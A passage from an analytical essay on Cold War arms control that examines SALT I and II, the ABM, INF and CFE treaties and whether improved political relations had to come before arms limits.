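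The Americans accepted the smaller number of launchers because they were not planning to build more anyway. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* explains that the United States had essentially frozen its missile numbers by 1969, while the Soviet Union was rapidly adding land-based missiles and submarines. Gray was therefore right that, on the American side, SALT recorded the existing balance. The freeze limited the Soviet Union more if Moscow would otherwise have kept building at the same rate, which is hard to establish without knowing its plans.

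### What they left free

The Interim Agreement counted launchers, not the warheads each missile carried. The United States was already fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a separate target, and the State Department confirmed in its letter that this could continue. By the late 1970s, the United States had replaced 550 older Minuteman missiles with a version that carried three warheads. It had also fitted 31 submarines with 16 Poseidon missiles apiece, each carrying about ten warheads. Together, these 1,046 launchers could deliver roughly 6,600 warheads.

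Only the United States had missiles with multiple warheads in 1972. Sokov's *US-Soviet Arms Control During Détente* (2019) calls overlooking them a Soviet concession. The Soviet Union successfully tested its own in 1973 and eventually put more warheads on each missile than the Americans did, which alarmed Washington. By Miller's count, American warheads doubled and Soviet warheads tripled over the decade, largely because of these missiles.

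The agreement also left out bombers and land-based missiles on mobile launchers. It limited "heavy" missiles, but the two delegations never agreed on a definition. According to the *Interim Agreement* (1972), as posted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans announced their own on the day of the signing. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile, the SS-19, that was heavy by the American definition but did not violate the agreement.

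### Which came first?

President Lyndon Johnson announced in July 1968 that the United States and the Soviet Union would hold talks on strategic weapons. In August Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the United States shelved the talks. This is good evidence that bad relations can delay arms control. But the talks opened fifteen months later with Soviet troops still in Czechoslovakia, so Washington needed some time to pass but did not need the dispute to be settled.

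| Date | Arms talks | Wider relations |
|---|---|---|
| November 1969 | Talks open in Helsinki | The war in Vietnam continues |
| April 1970 | The United States proposes very low limits on missile defences, and the Soviet Union accepts the idea | |
| August 1970 | | West Germany and the Soviet Union sign a treaty accepting existing borders |
| May 1971 | Nixon announces a framework for limits on both defences and missiles | Talks on Berlin are unfinished |
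| July 1971 | | Nixon announces that he will visit China |
| September 1971 | The two governments sign agreements on accidental war and the hotline | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France sign an agreement on Berlin |
| February 1972 | | Nixon visits Beijing |
| May 1972 | Nixon and Brezhnev sign SALT I | The United States mines North Vietnam's harbours |

The two sides reached the central bargain on missile defences before the political landmarks of détente. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, John D. Maurer (not the historian of the naval races) writes that the Soviet negotiators accepted low limits in principle as soon as the Americans proposed them in April 1970. The framework of May 1971 also came before the Berlin agreement, which secured Western access to a city at the centre of two of the worst crises of the Cold War. The final SALT I agreements were signed after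 the Berlin agreement.

Whether détente came first therefore depends on when it began. Sokov dates it from 1969 and thinks its atmosphere probably helped start the talks. But the opening of the talks is one of the main reasons for choosing that year, so the argument is partly circular. If we count only signs of détente unrelated to weapons, such as Berlin and the West German treaty, political steps alternated with steps on arms. We would expect this pattern if each helped the other, but a common cause could also have produced it.

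The two governments described the relationship both ways. In the preamble to the Interim Agreement, they said they were convinced that SALT I would contribute to "the relaxation of international tension". Three days after signing it, they issued a declaration of Basic Principles for their relations. The preamble to the second treaty, signed in 1979 and given in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, described the parties as "proceeding from" those principles, which presented arms control as a product of good relations rather than a source of them. Diplomats write preambles to sound agreeable, so neither wording is strong evidence.

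Rapprochement is easier to rule out as a precondition for SALT I. The Berlin agreement settled one real dispute, but the United States and the Soviet Union had not resolved their wider conflict or changed their aims. SALT I is therefore strong evidence that states can limit their arms without first resolving their political conflict.

### Did linkage change Soviet conduct?

Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, at first wanted political progress before arms talks. *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970*, a State Department collection of documents, includes Kissinger's note of a meeting on 2 January 1969 with Boris Sedov, a Soviet intelligence officer at the embassy in Washington. Kissinger told him that the new administration wanted more progress in Vietnam and the Middle East before it committed to arms talks. At a meeting later that month, Nixon looked for ways to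 get Soviet help with Hanoi and called the talks "certainly the carrot".

Sedov had brought a message in which Moscow argued the opposite, that differences between the two countries should not interfere with gradual agreements. Moscow put disarmament first among the subjects. As in 1912, each government's view of what should come first suited its own interests.

Linkage was a precondition for the talks for only a few months. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, an American envoy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1969 that Washington hoped to discuss a date and place for the talks soon. Nixon had not yet decided how to proceed. When the talks opened in November, there was still no settlement in Vietnam or the Middle East.

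The talks also did not make the Soviet Union noticeably more cautious elsewhere. Kissinger's *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* lists many crises from these years. Soviet-armed Syrian troops invaded Jordan, the Soviet Union began building a submarine base in Cuba, and the two powers backed opposite sides in the India–Pakistan war of 1971. In the spring of 1972, North Vietnam used Soviet arms to launch a huge offensive against the South.

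Nixon responded by bombing North Vietnam and mining its harbours less than three weeks before he signed SALT I. Kissinger thought this put the whole relationship with Moscow at risk, but Brezhnev went ahead with the summit. He evidently cared more about it than about showing solidarity with Hanoi. This may be the best evidence that the prospect of agreements affected Soviet behaviour, though the effect was that Moscow tolerated American conduct, and North Vietnam kept fighting.

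Linkage worked better in the other direction, when Washington used a political dispute to get better terms on weapons. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty on missile defences alone, which would have left it free to keep building missiles. Kissinger believed Moscow was anxious for a Berlin agreement, so he was prepared to hold up the Berlin talks until it accepted limits on both missiles and missile defences, even if the delay brought down the West German government. In late May 1971 he told Nixon he had instructed the American ambassador to drag the talks out.

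Kissinger also hoped that the opening to China would let Washington "whipsaw" Moscow and Beijing. The Soviet Union did accept the link between defences and missiles, but Garrity and Mahan also cite Soviet economic problems and the bargaining value of Safeguard, the planned American defensive system, as reasons. Nobody can say how much the pressure over Berlin contributed.

### Détente, parity or satellites?

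Détente can explain some of the timing of SALT I. Nixon and Kissinger saw SALT as a tactical part of a broader policy towards Moscow, and the White House tapes show that Nixon also wanted the credit at home. He said privately that he and Kissinger must not do anything wrong for public relations reasons, but added that he did not want to "horse around" either. Détente explains the agreement's terms less well, since they owe more to the military balance and to Congress.

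In 1964 the Soviet Union had roughly 200 intercontinental missiles and the United States more than 800. By 1972 the Soviet Union was ahead in launchers and the United States in warheads, so each could freeze some weapons without accepting overall inferiority. Funding for American weapons was also uncertain. The Senate came close to cancelling the Safeguard missile defense system in August 1969, when Vice President Spiro Agnew had to break a 50–50 tie. The historian James Cameron argues in *The Double Game* (2018) that Nixon privately disliked nuclear parity but accepted it because Congress would not support the alternative.

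John D. Maurer shows that much of American policy was competitive. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement might preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics would eventually produce a much better defensive system than the Soviet Union could build. They wanted twelve Safeguard sites, but after the Senate vote they concluded that Congress would not pay for them soon. They therefore supported a strict limit that would hold the Soviet Union to what Congress would allow the United States to build.

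The ABM Treaty may have had some depth, even though the Senate had already decided the matter. In 1970 Laird and Packard began to think that Congress might fund four sites after all, and they tried to reopen the terms. The Defense Department first demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. It later proposed a new system with thousands of short-range interceptors next to the silos, while the Soviet Union would remain limited to defending Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that the Soviets would accept only equality. Congress might have rejected these plans too, but the treaty ruled them out.

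Laird and Packard still gained something from the treaty, which permitted research and some testing and let either country withdraw on six months' notice if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Arms controllers could see it as a permanent ban on a dangerous technology, while the Pentagon could see it as a pause until Congress changed its mind. If Gray was right that the treaty suited Moscow too, both sides may have signed to gain an advantage.

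The third explanation is that satellites made the agreement possible. Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with a 1964 American proposal to freeze both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences. The proposal called for extensive inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow refused. American officials also had two concerns that no version of the freeze could satisfy. They decided in private that inspections of American missile factories would not be in the national interest, but also that without inspections they could not tell whether the Soviet Union was complying.

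In SALT I, the United States dropped its demand for inspectors and relied on national technical means, chiefly satellites. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. The negotiators also limited launchers instead of missiles, because satellites could count silos and submarines but could not reliably count missiles, which might be in storage.

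Coe and Vaynman's comparison explains the form of SALT I very well, but it is less convincing on why the freeze failed and SALT I succeeded. American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since August 1960, so if satellites made the difference, it was because they had become better and more trusted. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that the Soviet Union also objected in 1964 because a freeze would have left it behind in numbers of weapons. That objection had gone by 1972, but in 1964 even perfect satellites would probably not have persuaded Moscow to accept a freeze.

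All three explanations should account for the omission of multiple warheads. Satellites could not see inside a missile's nose cone, but the United States could track Soviet flight tests by radar, and a country would be reluctant to rely on a complicated new weapon it had never tested. A ban on testing might therefore have been verifiable without inspectors. Some American officials and outside experts wanted a complete ban on testing and deployment, but Nixon and Kissinger rejected it. The simplest explanation is that the United States was ahead and did not want to stop.

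The American government probably would not have accepted limits without satellites to verify them, and the Soviet government probably would not have accepted them without rough parity. Neither condition required especially good relations. Détente seems to have affected when the two governments signed, and perhaps how hard they tried to reach an agreement, more than what they were willing to give up.

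### The collapse of détente

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state, objected to the larger number of Soviet launchers. In 1972 Congress adopted his demand that any future treaty set equal limits. He then turned to trade with the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which became law in January 1975 and denied normal tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration. Moscow responded by cancelling a trade agreement. The number of Jews leaving the Soviet Union fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to 13,000 in 1975, although most of the fall came before the amendment passed. It then rose to a record 51,000 in 1979, when Soviet leaders hoped that the Senate would approve a new arms treaty, and dropped sharply after those hopes ended. Public demands seem to have worked less well than the prospect of a reward, but other things changed in those years too.

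The competition in poorer countries also continued. Sokov writes that Soviet leaders regarded détente as another form of class struggle and thought American retrenchment gave them a chance to expand their influence. In 1975 the Soviet Union helped supply and transport Cuban troops fighting in Angola's civil war. The next year the American government officially stopped using the word "détente". In 1977 and 1978 Soviet weapons and Cuban troops helped Ethiopia defeat a Somali invasion. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, later wrote that SALT "lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden", the region over which the two countries had fought.

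That was premature, because Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. The treaty limited each country to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. Within that total, each could have no more than 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads and bombers with long-range cruise missiles, which SALT I had not limited. This broader treaty came three years after Washington had stopped using the word "détente", though it had taken seven years of work.

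On 3 January 1980, a week after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II. Ratification already looked doubtful, because many senators thought that the treaty favoured the Soviet Union or that Washington could not verify Soviet compliance. The poor prospects for ratification, and NATO's decision in December to put new American missiles in Western Europe, had left Moscow with less to lose, so any threat to withhold the treaty would have had little effect.

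Yet both countries mostly kept to the limits. When the Interim Agreement expired in 1977, each said it would continue to observe it. They treated SALT II much the same way, and in 1985 the United States retired an old missile submarine to stay within the ceilings. The Soviet Union never scrapped the 250 or so launchers that ratification would have required it to give up. The arrangement lasted until Reagan ended it in 1986.

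The Reagan administration alleged seven Soviet violations of arms control agreements in 1984, thirteen in 1985 and eighteen in 1986. American Foreign Relations, an online encyclopedia, cites a 1988 study led by Gloria Duffy that found all but one of these charges inaccurate, ambiguous or out of date. Duffy's team still criticised the Soviet Union for stretching the agreements' terms and being stubborn about complaints. It found that compliance on both sides clearly outweighed non-compliance over the whole period.

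Complying with SALT II was fairly easy, because its high ceilings left plenty of room for new weapons. The ABM Treaty is a better test of whether arms control can survive poor relations. It lasted through the Soviet war in Afghanistan and Reagan's plan for a large new missile defence, and although the Soviet Union broke it with the radar at Krasnoyarsk, neither country deployed a nationwide system. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that the United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002, when relations with Moscow were far better than in the early 1980s. That timing is the opposite of what we would expect if the treaty had only reflected good relations.

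### What linkage assumes

Kissinger wanted SALT and other agreements to give Soviet leaders "a compelling stake" in a peaceful relationship, which they would risk losing if they caused trouble elsewhere. This argument for linkage depends on arms control being able to influence political conduct, so it contradicts the view of Gray's followers that arms control cannot improve relations.

The stricter argument is that Moscow should have behaved better before it got any treaty, because a treaty signed during a political conflict deceives the public about the danger. But refusing to ratify SALT II could put pressure on Moscow only if Moscow valued the treaty. If Moscow valued it because it harmed the United States, the Senate should have rejected it however well the Soviet Union behaved in Africa.

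Sokov argues against linkage, saying that arms control was meant to make the rivalry safer, not to end it. Détente tried to adjust the conflict and failed, while arms control had a narrower purpose and outlasted it. If he is right, a government that suspends talks in a crisis gives up a safety measure when it most needs one, harming itself as well as its rival. This assumes that both sides gain from the limits, which is fair for the ABM Treaty but perhaps generous for the Interim Agreement, which did not limit the most dangerous new missiles.

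Miller's argument that voters will link arms control to Soviet conduct whatever a president decides is also a problem for opponents of linkage. Carter did not make SALT II conditional on Soviet conduct in Africa, but he still lost the chance to ratify it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Public opinion can also push a reluctant government to resume negotiations. Sokov writes that when the Reagan administration tried to pause arms control in the early 1980s, opposition was so strong that talks resumed while relations were still very bad, though the talks achieved little at first.

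## Did Gorbachev's change of policy produce the INF and CFE treaties?

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. The Soviet Union then signed two treaties that required the destruction of far more weapons than SALT had. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of November 1990 set equal limits on the tanks, guns and aircraft of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with the communist states of Eastern Europe.

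Neither treaty looked likely before Gorbachev, so both seem to support the view that relations must improve first, but he signed them in very different political settings. Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan and the Berlin Wall was still standing when he signed INF. By the time he signed CFE, Germany had reunited and the Warsaw Pact was falling apart.

### The missile talks before Gorbachev

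In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile whose three warheads could reach almost any target in Western Europe. Vitaly Kataev, a senior official in the Communist Party's defence-industry department, later told American interviewers that a few men in charge of defence had made the decision alone, without expert advice but with plenty of encouragement from the missile factories. Savranskaya and Blanton use his account in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* to show how the arms industry could push a programme through with little thought for its political consequences. If Kataev was right, the missile that started the crisis served no considered foreign policy aim, which counts against Gray's premise that weapons always do.

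In December 1979 NATO decided to offer talks and, if they failed, to put new American missiles in Western Europe. These were the Pershing II, a ballistic missile, and the Gryphon, which *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts* (Ford, 2025) describes as a land-based version of the Tomahawk cruise missile. In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the Soviet Union would scrap all its existing SS-20s and NATO would cancel its planned deployment. The following July the two chief negotiators privately worked out a compromise that would have allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe and ruled out the Pershing II. Neither government accepted it, and the historian Kieninger dates the Soviet rejection to September 1982.

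Relations then became much worse. In *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, Greiner describes Soviet leaders worrying about the possibility of war in 1983, although he thinks it an exaggeration to call that the most dangerous year of the Cold War. On 1 September Soviet air defences mistook a Korean airliner for an American spy plane and shot it down, killing 269 people. On 26 September a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and it took 17 minutes to establish that there were none. In November NATO rehearsed the steps from conventional to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Greiner includes "Victory Is Possible", a 1980 article by Colin Gray and Keith Payne, among the signs of American belligerence in these years.

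The first Pershing IIs reached West Germany in late November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks. A year later Konstantin Chernenko, Gorbachev's old and ailing predecessor, wrote to Reagan to propose new negotiations. Hostility had therefore not stopped the two governments from negotiating. But Moscow still insisted that Reagan abandon the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), his plan for missile defences based partly in space.

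### How Gorbachev reached the zero option

Gorbachev took the same line at first. At his first summit with Reagan, in Geneva in November 1985, the two leaders agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but they made no progress on SDI. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, starting with medium-range missiles in Europe.

Savranskaya and Blanton show that this plan came from the General Staff, not from Gorbachev's reformers. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and his colleagues thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, which would give Moscow a propaganda victory. If the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union would still have more tanks. The officials in Washington who drafted the zero option had also expected the other side to reject it, but both Reagan and Gorbachev were serious about the proposals.

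At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in principle to remove medium-range missiles from Europe and keep only 100 warheads each elsewhere. Gorbachev would sign only if Reagan also accepted limits on SDI, and Reagan refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped this condition, so the two governments could conclude a treaty on medium-range missiles alone.

Gorbachev made his most controversial concession in April 1987, when George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, visited Moscow. He agreed to destroy the Oka, a new missile that Soviet engineers had tested only to 400 kilometres, although the treaty would cover ranges from 500. He did not invite Akhromeyev to that part of the meeting. The decision hurt Gorbachev politically at home, and the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called it a "state crime". In May a West German amateur pilot flew a light aircraft through Soviet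 air defences and landed in central Moscow, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. Yet Soviet documents from that October put the Oka's true range at up to 600 kilometres, which meant it did belong in the treaty, and recommended not telling the Americans.

The last obstacle was West Germany's 72 older Pershing missiles, which Chancellor Helmut Kohl agreed in August to give up. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. Brookings' *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2016) calls it the most dramatic nuclear arms reduction treaty of the Cold War. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692.

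The Soviet Union had made nearly all the concessions since 1983. The United States kept SDI, the British and French kept their nuclear weapons, and the INF Treaty's terms went further than the zero option that Moscow had rejected in 1981. Explaining the treaty therefore mainly requires explaining why Soviet policy changed.

### Where did "new thinking" come from?

Gorbachev's "new thinking" on foreign policy held that nobody could win a nuclear war and that neither superpower could be secure while the other felt threatened. This is close to the spiral model, and Gorbachev seems to have absorbed it partly by listening to others. In March 1987 Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told him that Soviet forces frightened Western Europeans, who remembered the invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, he repeatedly brought up her explanation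 when the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, discussed military doctrine.

Some scholars think ideas from abroad strongly influenced Gorbachev. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista concluded that scientists and peace activists who worked across the Cold War divide sometimes had a crucial effect on Soviet policy. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book, contrasts this with the "conservative mythology" that Reagan's hard line was decisive.

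Evangelista's cases are nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces, so they bear on INF mostly through SDI. The physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev helped to persuade Gorbachev that SDI would not work, which made it easier to stop insisting on limits on it. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident, called for a separate INF agreement at a forum in Moscow in early 1987. But the argument that finally persuaded Gorbachev came from his adviser Alexander Yakovlev, who wrote to him on 25 February that an American election was coming, so he had to sign a treaty on medium-range missiles quickly if he wanted one on long-range weapons while Reagan was in office. The Politburo agreed the next day.

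Some of the new thinking also originated within the Soviet Union, years before Gorbachev. Soviet war plans called for armies to advance 150 kilometres a day across a nuclear battlefield. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that the armies could not manage even 50, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. Until Gorbachev came to power, the planners could not say this openly, because party doctrine required them to assume victory.

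Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that Gorbachev's new ideas were largely a product of economic decline. In the decade before he took office, the Soviet economy grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than the American economy. Defence took 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet output, at least four times the American share. The country was also cut off from the networks of Western firms developing new technology together. In 1987 it made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made more than 8.6 million. A week before Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race "because we are already at the limit of our capabilities".

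Economic decline explains why any Soviet leader would have wanted relief. Leonid Brezhnev lectured his commanders about spending in 1982, and even Gorbachev's conservative colleagues wanted to reduce the cost of the Soviet Union's position abroad. But decline fits the timing of INF rather badly. Brooks and Wohlforth themselves note that Gorbachev began by raising military spending and escalating the war in Afghanistan, and that his foreign policy became truly radical only around 1988, when his economic plan had clearly failed. He had signed INF by then. Decline also did not determine the terms, since a leader who shared Sokolov's views could have looked for savings without giving up the Oka. Economic weakness made a change of policy likely, but Gorbachev and the people he promoted decided what the change would be.

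### Did NATO's missiles or Shultz's diplomacy matter more?

Conservatives usually credit NATO's resolve. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy attributes Soviet agreement to the American deployments and to the change of leadership in Moscow. Kieninger argues that the deployments brought Moscow back to the negotiating table, and quotes Shultz describing them as "the Pershing moment", when the Soviet Union failed to divide NATO.

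The deployments gave the United States something to trade. Soviet leaders feared that the Pershing II could destroy their command centres within minutes, and Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple". American specialists thought the missile lacked the range and accuracy to do this, but the Soviets did not believe them. Without that fear, Moscow would have had less reason to agree to eliminate such missiles on both sides. The deployments are also a counterexample to Trachtenberg's complaint that Washington delays its own weapons during talks, because NATO deployed these missiles while negotiating.

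Still, the Soviets first responded to the missiles by walking out of the talks. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that Reagan's belligerence had produced "just the opposite" of what Washington intended. The missiles were in place in both 1984 and 1987, so they cannot explain why Moscow refused the zero option the first time and accepted it the second, but Gorbachev's arrival can. From the two accounts, I think the missiles made the bargain more valuable to Moscow and it took a new leader to accept it.

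Shultz kept the talks going through quarrels that might have ended them. After taking office in 1982, he gave up linkage. In the spring of 1983, a month after Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", Shultz proposed new consulates and a cultural agreement. In April 1987, after the discovery of Soviet spying at the American embassy in Moscow, seventy senators and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted him to cancel the visit that produced the Oka concession. He went anyway, and later recalled that under the old idea of linkage "everything really would have just shut down". He was probably right, although his patience had achieved little on missiles before Gorbachev came to power.

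### An agreement between governments that were unsure of each other

Greiner thinks the INF Treaty succeeded because Reagan and Gorbachev came to trust one another. Vaynman (2026) argues almost the reverse, that doubt made the treaty possible. On 10 September 1987, three months before Reagan signed it, his officials met in his Miami hotel room to settle the remaining issues. They disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate.

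In Vaynman's theory, political upheaval can lead a suspicious government to risk a treaty with intrusive inspections. It can also lead states that had been cooperating informally to hedge by writing down their understanding and exchanging some information. In both cases, the governments become less sure of their old opinion of the rival but do not reverse it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government gains 10 from mutual restraint, loses 20 if it shows restraint while its rival cheats, and gets 0 if there is no restraint at all. Running a lightly monitored agreement subtracts 0.5 but reduces the loss from cheating to 12, because the government finds out sooner. Intrusive inspections subtract 2, partly because they expose the government's own secrets, but reduce the loss to 4.

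| Chance that the rival will comply | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Intrusive inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 7.3 | Informal restraint |
| 85% | 5.5 | 6.2 | 5.9 | Light monitoring |
| 45% | −6.5 | −2.6 | 0.3 | Intrusive inspections |
| 10% | −17 | −10.3 | −4.6 | No restraint |

Gray's paradox describes the top and bottom rows, where states either do not need a treaty or cannot have one. Vaynman argues that there are cases in between. A government in the third row signs even though it still thinks its rival will probably cheat.

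Vaynman's account fits the American side of INF well, since officials who fully trusted Moscow would probably not have wanted the most intrusive inspections any arms treaty had yet contained. The evidence for the Soviet side is thinner. In December 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's falling popularity and the scandal over his government's secret arms sales to Iran. Vaynman infers that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether Reagan was now serious about restraint, though she acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce. Yakovlev's memorandum suggests that American politics mattered instead because the presidential election gave Gorbachev a deadline.

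The earlier Soviet successions are a harder problem for Vaynman. Yuri Andropov replaced Brezhnev in November 1982 and Chernenko replaced Andropov in February 1984, but neither change led to a treaty. She distinguishes Gorbachev's arrival from theirs, and it was clearly different, since he replaced senior officials and changed the Soviet position. But these acts gave Washington information about what he wanted as well as making it less sure of its old beliefs, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the uncertainty from the effect of the good news.

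Jervis's and Vaynman's explanations can be combined. A real change of policy in Moscow explains why the Soviet Union offered such generous terms, and Vaynman explains how Washington could accept them before it knew how real the change was. If both are right, the INF treaty required a change of policy on one side, but the two governments did not have to settle their conflict first, or even agree that it was ending.

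### What did INF do to relations?

Kieninger calls the INF treaty a catalyst for later talks and says it helped to end the Cold War peacefully. Relations improved quickly after Gorbachev signed it in December 1987. Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan in May 1988, and that summer Reagan said in Moscow that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. But the Politburo had decided in late 1986, a year before the signing, that it wanted to leave Afghanistan, so the treaty cannot have caused that decision.

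INF did not convince the next American president, George H. W. Bush, either. He took office in January 1989 and spent months reviewing policy towards Moscow, while his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said publicly that the Cold War was not over. Gorbachev also did not get what he most wanted from the treaty. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) describes his goal as a further treaty to halve long-range weapons, but the two countries did not sign one until July 1991, two and a half years after Reagan left office.

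Kydd's work on costly signals suggests why the INF Treaty reassured people less than we might expect. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but it kept far more tanks in Europe. With that advantage, even an expansionist government might have been glad to see American nuclear missiles leave. Thatcher had made this objection to Reagan after he and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik.

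Gorbachev gave a more convincing signal on 7 December 1988, when he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million men without asking for anything in return. The cuts included 10,000 tanks in Europe and several tank divisions in Eastern Europe, which a government planning to attack would have wanted to keep. Gorbachev decided on the cuts under economic pressure. When the Politburo later discussed whether to publish the true cost of defence, he refused because the cuts would then have seemed absurdly small.

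INF may have helped make this step possible. Without the Pershing II, Soviet leaders had less reason to fear a sudden attack, so they could take more risks. As the medium-range missiles were removed, NATO governments worried more about Soviet tanks and the remaining short-range nuclear weapons, most of which would have exploded in Germany. "The shorter the missile, the deader the German," said Volker Rühe, a West German politician. These worries caused a serious argument within NATO, but they also made talks on conventional forces more urgent. The treaty's clearest effect on the rivalry was therefore to change what the two sides negotiated next, rather than to improve relations between them.

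### CFE and the end of the Warsaw Pact

NATO and the Warsaw Pact had spent more than fifteen years in Vienna discussing troop cuts in central Europe, with no result. In 1988 NATO estimated that it had about 16,000 tanks in Europe and the Pact more than 50,000. No Soviet leader before Gorbachev would consider equal limits, which would have required the Pact to give up most of its tanks and NATO few or none.

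New talks opened in Vienna in March 1989, and 22 countries signed the resulting CFE Treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. The treaty gave each bloc the same ceilings on five classes of weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and also limited how many any one country could have.

| Class of weapon | Limit for each bloc | Limit for any one country |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
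| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The Warsaw Pact was breaking up while the diplomats negotiated these numbers. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in the second half of 1989. By March 1990 the Soviet Union had agreed to withdraw its troops from Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and in September it agreed to leave eastern Germany by the end of 1994. The Pact dissolved in July 1991. The CFE treaty set equal limits for East and West, but the Soviet Union could no longer count on its allies' share, so in practice it accepted a large inferiority.

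CFE is therefore the better case for Gray. Moscow had changed its aims before the talks began, and by the time it signed, it had given up the position in Europe that its tanks were there to hold. That was rapprochement by any definition, and it preceded the treaty. The Warsaw Pact had, however, accepted NATO's figure of 20,000 tanks in May 1989, before the revolutions but after Gorbachev decided to retrench. That decision produced the concession on tanks and also made him unwilling to save the communist governments by force. Brooks and Wohlforth's economic explanation fits CFE much better than INF, because the Soviet budget deficit rose from about 2 per cent of output in 1986 to 11 per cent in 1989 and 14 per cent in 1990.

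The treaty still did more than record what had already happened. Before the signing, Soviet generals moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. They also tried to exempt three army divisions by transferring them to the navy. They would hardly have done this unless the limits mattered. Western governments delayed ratification until Moscow backed down over the divisions in June 1991. By the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons, under inspection. Governments that have decided to cut their forces can change their minds, but this is much harder once they have destroyed the weapons.

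Arms limits also helped bring about the political settlement. Moscow was reluctant to let a united Germany join NATO. In August 1990 the West German government promised at the Vienna talks to limit the united country's forces to 370,000 men, which made unification easier for Gorbachev to accept and defend at home. Diplomats used a limit on forces to secure a political agreement, as they had at Washington in 1922. Gray's sequence, in which political change comes before arms control, fits the overall course of events from 1988 to 1990 but not every step.

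### How the treaties ended

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia inherited the INF Treaty and most of the Soviet obligations under CFE. Inspections under INF ended on schedule in 2001. American intelligence later concluded that by the mid-2000s Russia had begun developing a land-based cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. The Cipher Brief notes that in every annual report from 2014 to 2018 the State Department accused Russia of violating the treaty, and that Russia always denied it. Kieninger dates the missile's deployment to 2017. The United States withdrew from the treaty on 2 August 2019.

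CFE broke down more openly. In 1996 the parties relaxed its limits on Russian forces near the country's northern and southern borders, which Russia had exceeded during its war in Chechnya. In 1999 they signed a new version that replaced the limits for blocs with limits for individual countries, since several former Pact members were joining NATO. NATO governments would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia stopped implementing the original treaty in December 2007 and formally left on 7 November 2023, during its full-scale war against Ukraine. NATO members suspended the treaty in response.

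A follower of Gray would expect the treaties to arrive with good relations and collapse when relations soured, as they did. The record does show that neither treaty could keep relations good or survive a long period of hostility intact. That counts against the hope that a signed agreement will keep improving relations between its parties.

The treaties' later collapse is much weaker evidence that good relations were necessary to reach them than that good relations were necessary to maintain them. Signing a treaty may take less goodwill than maintaining it for thirty years, or it may take more. Causation can also run the other way, because Russia's cheating on INF and its suspension of CFE were among the reasons relations worsened.

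Both treaties had other problems. INF left China and other countries near Russia free to build the missiles it banned. Vladimir Putin complained about this in 2007, and the first Trump administration also cited China's missiles when it withdrew from the treaty. CFE divided Europe between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved and some of its former members joined NATO, so even friendly governments would have had to renegotiate the treaty.

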